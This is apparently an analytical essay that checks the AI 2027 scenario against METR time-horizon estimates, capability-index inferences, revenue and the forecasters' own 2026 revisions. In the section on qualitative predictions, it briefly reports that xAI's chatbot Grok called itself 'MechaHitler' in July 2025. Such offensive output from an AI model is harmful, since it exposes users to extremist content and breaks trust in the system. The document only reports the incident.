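Greenblatt had expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, that pace gives 11 hours in early September 2026 and a 40-hour work week in July 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours ten months sooner. Part of that lead comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours. Starting from that higher figure, Astra would still be nearly seven months early.

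GPT-5 was a poor guide to the trend. Readers were right to conclude from it that the published curve was too steep for 2025, but those who also concluded that AI had returned to its slower historical pace were proved wrong within a year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's task suite could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, so the estimate is closer to a lower bound than a midpoint. METR labelled the entry "early", and the model it tested may not have matched the released one exactly.

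When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the 50% version of the trendline was at 13.3 hours. The model was therefore 0.6 months ahead of the line, with a range from 1.6 months behind to 4.1 months ahead.

Mythos Preview compares less favourably with the trendline at the 80% horizon. With GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours. With Opus 4.5's ratio, it corresponds to 1.5 hours. The trendline was at 3.4 hours, so on these estimates Mythos Preview was between half a month and three months behind. Including measurement error widens the range to between six months behind and three months ahead.

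So the model was roughly on the line. Whether that supports superexponential growth depends on what other curves predicted. Every curve in the next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes on 1 April 2025.

| Curve | 50% horizon on 7 April 2026 | Inside the 95% interval? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | No | Below 0.001 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.4 hours | No | 0.02 |
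| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 7.9 hours | No | 0.09 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 15% shorter | 9.1 hours | Yes | 0.22 |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 15% shorter | 13.3 hours | Yes | 0.85 |
| Exponential, doubling every 3 months | 16.5 hours | Yes | 1.00 |

The result is strong evidence against a return to the seven-month pace, but it establishes little else. The AI 2027 line and an exponential with a three-month doubling time fit it about equally well. Any exponential with a doubling time between 2.1 and 3.9 months falls inside the interval, and METR had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days in January. Even the gentler superexponential, with 10% shrinkage, fits the result less well than the three-month exponential.

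The support figures also overstate the certainty, because they include only measurement error. Real models scatter around any trend, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did. If the typical scatter is half a doubling, support for the 4.5-month exponential rises from 0.02 to 0.16, which is weak but not negligible. Mythos Preview was likely to fall above the trend, since it was also well above trend on Anthropic's capabilities index and the smaller Opus 4.7 was not.

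The comparison also mixes task suites, since the 59-minute starting point comes from METR's old suite and the 16-hour figure from the new one. The new suite raised Opus 4.5's time horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Undoing an 11% increase would put Mythos Preview 0.3 months ahead of the line instead of 0.6, and undoing a 55% increase would put it 0.9 months behind. None of these adjustments is large, but together they exceed the 0.6-month lead.

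### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Faisal reported that the model had a time horizon of a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, the horizon was roughly double the one that Cotra had extrapolated for the end of 2026 from the 2019–2025 trend.

Astra was still below the AI 2027 trendline. The 50% trendline was at 77 hours on the launch date, which puts Astra 1.6 months behind. At 80%, the same two ratios as before give Astra a horizon of 3.7 to 7.3 hours, compared with 19.5 hours on the trendline, so it was 2.5 to 4.5 months behind.

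Those verdicts depend on the length of the first doubling, which *AI 2027* never stated. If it took 4.5 months instead of four, the 50% line would have been at 36 hours in early September, and Astra, the most capable model of the autumn, would have been slightly ahead of the line instead of behind it.

With Mythos Preview in April, the frontier was about level with the 50% line, but by September it was at about half the line's value. A steady exponential would fall behind an upward-bending line in this way. However, the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval was already more than a third below the line, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so these two points can't establish that the frontier is falling behind.

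### Inferring a horizon for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. A model this new can be placed before anyone has measured its horizon, by inferring one from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The inference needs a reference model with both a horizon and an index score, and a rate of exchange between points and doublings. Epoch AI originally found about 5 points per doubling. If the reference model has horizon h₀ and score C₀, a model with score C has an inferred horizon of

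h = h₀ · 2^((C − C₀) / 5)

GPT-6 Astra offers a check on the rule. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on the new task suite. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, which implies a horizon of 33 hours. Epoch AI's November newsletter listed it at 169, which implies 49 hours. METR's figure of a working week falls between the two. The rule held up well over a year of rapid progress, but a three-point increase in the score raises the implied horizon by about half.

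Fable 5.2 scored 174. The inferred horizon depends on the reference model and the rate of exchange:

| Points per doubling | Starting from GPT-5 (150) | Starting from GPT-6 Astra (169) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 227 hours | 95 hours |
| 5 | 99 hours | 80 hours |
| 6 | 57 hours | 71 hours |

Starting from a nearby reference model keeps the error from using the wrong rate small. The three rates give answers within a factor of 1.4 of each other if we start from Astra, but the answers differ fourfold if we start from GPT-5. However, any error in METR's estimate for Astra carries over in full.

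If Fable 5.2's horizon was 80 hours, which is the best guess, it was about two months behind the 50% line, which had reached 233 hours by then. The figures in the table range from three months behind the line to level with it. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, so it would have about the same inferred horizon.

The index combines scores from different subjects, which may cause more error than the conversion from index points to hours. Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall, two points below GPT-6 Astra, but 167 on software engineering benchmarks alone, three points above Astra. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the overall scores imply a horizon of 30 hours for Fable 5.1, and the software scores imply 61. METR's tasks are mostly software, so 61 hours is probably the better estimate. The 80-hour estimate for Fable 5.2 may be too low for the same reason.

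The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an interval about 7 points wide, which corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in the horizon. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The new method gives better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models, which helps here because the inference depends on the difference between two scores.

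Other benchmarks can be used instead of the index to estimate a model's time horizon, but they have the same weakness. Horizons estimated from WeirdML doubled about every five months, a similar rate to METR's at the time, but were almost four times as long as METR's. Inferred horizons are more reliable for measuring the rate of progress than for placing a model on a trendline, which depends on the horizon's length.

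Ramez Naam's charts contain an inferred horizon of this kind. In a comparison of 80% horizons, Naam puts the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch. That would have been slightly ahead of the AI 2027 trendline. But it is hard to reconcile with METR's later result. At the ratios between 50% and 80% horizons in recent models, it implies a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours, and Astra's was about 40. The figure looks much more plausible as a 50% horizon, because the 5-point rule gives Fable 5.1 a 50% horizon of 25 hours. If Naam's figure is a 50% horizon, part of the large gap he found between forecasts and real work comes from the inference.

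A horizon of 80 hours on METR's tasks is also weak evidence that a model can do two weeks of someone's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Comparisons that go wrong

- Setting a 50% horizon against the 80% line. For Opus 4.5, this turns a lag of four months into a lead of more than five.
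- Using the original chart, which was too high in 2025. A model that missed its four-hour mark at the end of that year could still have been on the curve the authors meant to draw.
- Mixing task suites. METR's re-estimate moved GPT-5 two months further ahead on the 50% line, although the model itself was the same.
- Treating every release as the frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes when o3 was already at 92, which was a fact about one model and not about the pace of AI.
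- Confusing a model's running time with its horizon. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could code continuously for 30 hours, but its 50% horizon was under two hours. METR lists this among the common misreadings of its work.
- Comparing different models from different sources. Naam found that horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure when both described the same model, and 133 times when the inferred horizon was for the September frontier.
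- Leaving out the interval. "Two months behind" means very little if the measurement also allows two months ahead.

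## Judging the scenario on several indicators

Comparing a model with the trendline tests only one of AI 2027's claims. The scenario also gives dates and values for a benchmark score, the leading company's revenue and valuation, computing power and the speed of AI research, and it describes events such as a national AI drive in China. Progress on these indicators has been uneven. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario while a prominent coding benchmark was well behind it, so supporters and critics could each cite a number in their favor.

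### Turning the story into a scorecard

A grader can avoid this kind of selection by listing the claims before looking up the results. A claim is easy to grade if it names a quantity, a value and a date. Each one then gets a pace:

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

A pace of 1 means the quantity rose as much as predicted by the chosen date, and 0.5 means it rose half as much. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as time horizons and revenue, the formula should use logarithms. If a milestone arrived late, the grader can instead divide the number of months it should have taken by the number it took. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In AI 2027, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months to reach that level, in October, so the pace is about a third.

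The clearest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to the AI Futures Project. AI had made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress, a pace of 0.19. A commenter under tdo's post noticed the shortfall in August 2025, but put the best score at the time of the scenario's publication at about 64%. Starting from that baseline more than doubles the pace, to 0.5.

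SWE-bench results also surprised other forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analysed a survey whose respondents expected the best score at the end of 2025 to be 88%. It was 81%. The same respondents expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. Judging progress by benchmarks alone would have missed how quickly AI was becoming commercially useful.

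### The authors' grades for 2025

AI 2027's self-assessment, published in February 2026, put progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Indicator | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% coding horizon | Simulated trajectory | Pace of 1.04 |
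| 80% coding horizon | Original, faulty chart | Pace of 0.66 |
| Growth in computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on pace |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The AI Futures Project prefers the category average because it considers compute less important for tracking AI progress. That seems right, since a company can install its chips on schedule and still get less capability from them than it expected. But individual grades ran from below 20% to above 100%, so 65% does not describe the speed of any one process.

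Uplift, the project's term for how much AI speeds up research or coding, got the lowest grade, at about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. They did so after METR found, following the publication of AI 2027, that early-2025 AI tools had slowed software developers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their original estimate for the start. The AI Futures Project later wrote that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade is fair for the level of uplift, but it is weak evidence of how fast uplift was rising.

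The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As the story predicted, coding agents had become much more autonomous, and agents for personal errands had appeared but struggled to attract users. The story may have been wrong that chatbots would no longer misbehave as dramatically as in 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors were unsure how far users had prompted it. Judgments like these depend heavily on the graders' discretion, which is a particular concern because the authors were grading their own story.

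*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, graded the scenario more favorably. It put progress about one month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. That was generous about SWE-bench, on which no model had reached 85% even by December. Even a one-month lag is substantial, because the August predictions were due only about four months after publication. Fulfilling them in five months is 80% of the scenario's pace, and at that pace the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

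The authors used the same method to turn their grade into a forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then pushed the range back to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years.

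In July 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of overall progress to about 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the change may come from the choice of predictions. The August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. The first omission would raise the average, and the second would probably lower it. Revenue had by then overtaken the scenario. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

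### Grading the story and grading the forecasts

A pace below 1 counts against the dates in *AI 2027*, but its authors' median dates were later. To test those medians, we can calculate how slowly the scenario would have to unfold for a superhuman coder to arrive on each median date. In the table, we count from April 2025 and place each median in the middle of its year.

| Forecast made in April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Matching pace |
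|---|---|---|
| The story | March 2027 | 1.00 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | 0.59 |
| Lifland's median | 2030 | 0.37 |
| FutureSearch's median | 2033 | 0.23 |

Progress at 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace is still faster than all three of its authors' median forecasts imply. The same evidence can therefore show that the scenario was too aggressive and that its authors' forecasts were too cautious. The comparison assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful if growth in computing power slows or AI takes over more of the research.

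Scoring the probabilities themselves requires knowing the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Lifland's simulation originally gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and its corrected version gave 30%. If the coder arrives by then, the original scores 0.20 and the corrected version 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.30 and 0.09. Even once the outcome is known, a single event is little evidence about who forecasts well.

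### How the authors revised their forecasts in 2026

The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

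Most of the new evidence came from METR. The authors switched to its new task suite, which showed a faster trend, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

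Under a plain exponential, the change in doubling time mattered more than the change in the requirement. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and three working years are 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away. At 5.5 months each, those doublings take 69 months. Changing only the doubling time cuts this to 50 months, changing only the requirement cuts it to 60, and changing both cuts it to 44. The authors' forecasting model gives shorter times in every case because its growth is superexponential, but the revision still rested more on a measured trend than on an impression of one AI model.

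They also cited the growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation. This is their weakest reason, since many other researchers expected automation later.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead of time horizons. Uplift is how many times as fast engineers work with AI, and the simplest version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At Kokotajlo's five months per doubling, that takes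 21 months, until May 2028.

Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had been unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Staff may also overestimate their own productivity. A constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time much, but a bias that grew with enthusiasm for AI would make it look too short.

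### The November revision and the five-month lead

The authors made their largest revision less than three months later, on 10 November. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

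The main cause was METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Raising the twofold speedup to the power 0.8 gives 1.74, while taking 80% of the extra progress would give 1.8. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 or 3, and raising those values to the power 0.8 gives 1.2 and 2.4.

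Lifland and colleagues then compared this number with the scenario. OpenBrain's research also speeds up as its AI improves, so each level of AI-attributable acceleration corresponds to a date in the scenario. They found the scenario reaches 1.7 about five months after November 2026. Anthropic was therefore about five months ahead of OpenBrain on this indicator, regardless of its models' time horizons.

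The size of the lead depends heavily on how one converts the scenario's figures. AI 2027 gives the speedup for software research, which is 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of that year, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. The figure of 1.7 covers all AI progress, including gains from more computing power, which AI had not sped up. If software research provides half of progress, it has to run 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. OpenBrain reaches that speed around January 2027, so the lead would be about two months. If software research provides only a quarter, it has to run 3.8 times as fast, and the lead would be about four months. Comparing 1.7 with the scenario's 1.9 without this conversion would lead to the wrong conclusion that Anthropic was behind.

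Uncertainty in METR's estimate matters even more. If software accounts for half of progress, the low end of METR's range corresponds to OpenBrain's position in early 2026, about nine months behind schedule, and the high end to its position in March 2027, about four months ahead. So "five months ahead" is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it doesn't convey how uncertain that estimate is.

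The authors had not expected an acceleration this large. Their August model gave it less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. A result this surprising usually means that the model was partly wrong and the measurement was somewhat too high. If METR was five times as likely to report these figures when the true acceleration was at least 1.7 as when it was lower, the probability that it was at least 1.7 would rise from 4% to only about 17%. The authors had good reason to trust their model less than this calculation assumes, because they had already found large errors in its predecessor, but treating 1.7 as a fact discards nearly everything the model implied.

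They did test some alternatives. When they kept only the simulated futures in which acceleration reached 1.7 in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring acceleration to have been 1.2 in May gave a later date, because acceleration typically rises faster than that in the futures that reach 1.7 by November. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate with no further acceleration, and still put the milestone before the end of 2027.

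These methods agree partly because they share evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's surveys, its estimates of how much research it has automated, or METR's largely redacted assessment of the company. Other forecasters' reactions aren't independent either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people rethinking their timelines in response to the same METR report, and many others who remained sceptical. The authors called their attempt to explain the model's failure highly preliminary. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

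### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam objects that forecasters have been extrapolating from tests when they could look at AI doing actual work. Naam compared the AI 2027 line with data from OpenAI and Google on internal tasks. At 80% success, the line was 111 times OpenAI's horizon and 114 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to score them. Naam credits the forecasters with often having been strikingly accurate when no better data existed, and doesn't accuse them of carelessness.

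The internal horizons in this comparison are very short. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9. Naam's inferred horizon for the September frontier is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. AI researchers normally hand over jobs longer than 12 minutes as well, so it matters what OpenAI measured.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how coding agents affect the company's own research, using measures that include researchers' time, lines of code and numbers of experiments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated the tasks would take a person. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of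 two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's success curve through these two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough horizon for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's figure, but the 50% horizon is eight times as long. Progress inside OpenAI also looks fast at 50% but nearly flat at 80%. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower and kept the 80% horizon low, as in METR's measurements of some models. Both 80% figures lie far below the two bands, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The 50% horizon for October lies within the shorter band and is much more reliable.

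Naam is right that the gap from the AI 2027 line is widening. The line rose about fourteenfold between March and October, while OpenAI's horizon rose less than threefold, even at 50% success. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have risen almost fourfold over the same period. Growth was therefore slower on internal work than on METR's tasks, but much faster than the 80% horizon suggests.

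#### Whether the horizons are comparable

The ratio of 111 combines the scenario's error with a difference between kinds of task. In early September, the scenario's 80% line was at 19.5 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 3.7 to 7.3 hours. The line was therefore three to five times too high for the kind of task it describes. The remaining factor of roughly 18 to 37 comes from the difference between METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work.

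Part of that factor comes from whose time each organisation counts. METR times people who are new to a project, and in a test on METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own staff, who know the code, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take one to three and a half hours by METR's standard. Correcting for this would reduce the unexplained factor to between 1 and 7. The correction comes from a single small test, so it shows that the issue is large but doesn't give a precise size.

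METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR leaves the agent alone and scores the result automatically. At OpenAI a researcher can step in, and a task no longer counts as unassisted if the agent needed even one answer about what the researcher wanted. Some real tasks are also impossible or need information that only a person has, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the article. If one task in five always needed a person, agents could not exceed 80% success at any task length, however capable they became. If the share were 15%, OpenAI's October figures would imply an 80% horizon of 34 minutes on the remaining tasks, twice the uncorrected value.

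Another response, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, can't explain much. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a six-month lead would lengthen horizons only about threefold.

Redwood Research had estimated that horizons were 2 or 3 times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and didn't think this gap was growing quickly. For work that is easy and cheap to check, it found 50% horizons about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. OpenAI's results also vary by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single horizon for all internal work therefore averages over tasks on which AI is nearly dependable and tasks on which it usually fails.

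Naam's comparison is therefore a weak test of the trendline, which charts METR-style coding tasks and was too high by a factor of three to five. It is a much better test of how people interpret the trendline, and it is strong evidence against reading "tasks that take years" as a prediction that AI could take over a year-long project at OpenAI.

### Ahead on research, behind on horizons

An agent that often fails without help can still greatly speed up a researcher's work, because the researcher can check and repair its output. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and the agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes and repairing a failed attempt takes another hour, the researcher spends 52 minutes on average, less than a third of the original time. The speedup is this large even though three hours is far beyond the agent's 80% horizon.

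People can also fix agents' failed attempts. Agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October, so if people fixed enough attempts to complete another 35%, the total would be 70%. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI described in September how it was using AI to speed up its own research, and even a month later its agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. Researchers can also run many agents at once. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, while OpenAI maintained that humans were still central to AI development.

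Saving time doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments still need computing power. The speedup may also differ between companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although Google had begun to automate some components with people still involved. The scenario's timeline follows the leading company, so Google's finding doesn't refute the estimate for Anthropic, but it is a reason not to apply that estimate to the whole field.

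In AI 2027, these indicators move together more closely than they have in reality. OpenBrain's research reaches the speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to Anthropic only when 80% horizons on the chart are hundreds or thousands of hours long. Public models had 80% horizons of perhaps 4 to 7 hours in September 2026. The AI 2027 trajectory reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, which would take at least four more doublings in four months.

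If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI can speed up research at much shorter horizons than the scenario assumed, and forecasts that require a one-year horizon probably predict the speedup too late. If the estimate is too high, the short horizons are the better indicator of progress, and research is not yet ahead of the scenario. Averaging the two indicators into one pace would hide this disagreement, which matters more for the next two years than whether the scenario's overall grade is 65% or 90%.
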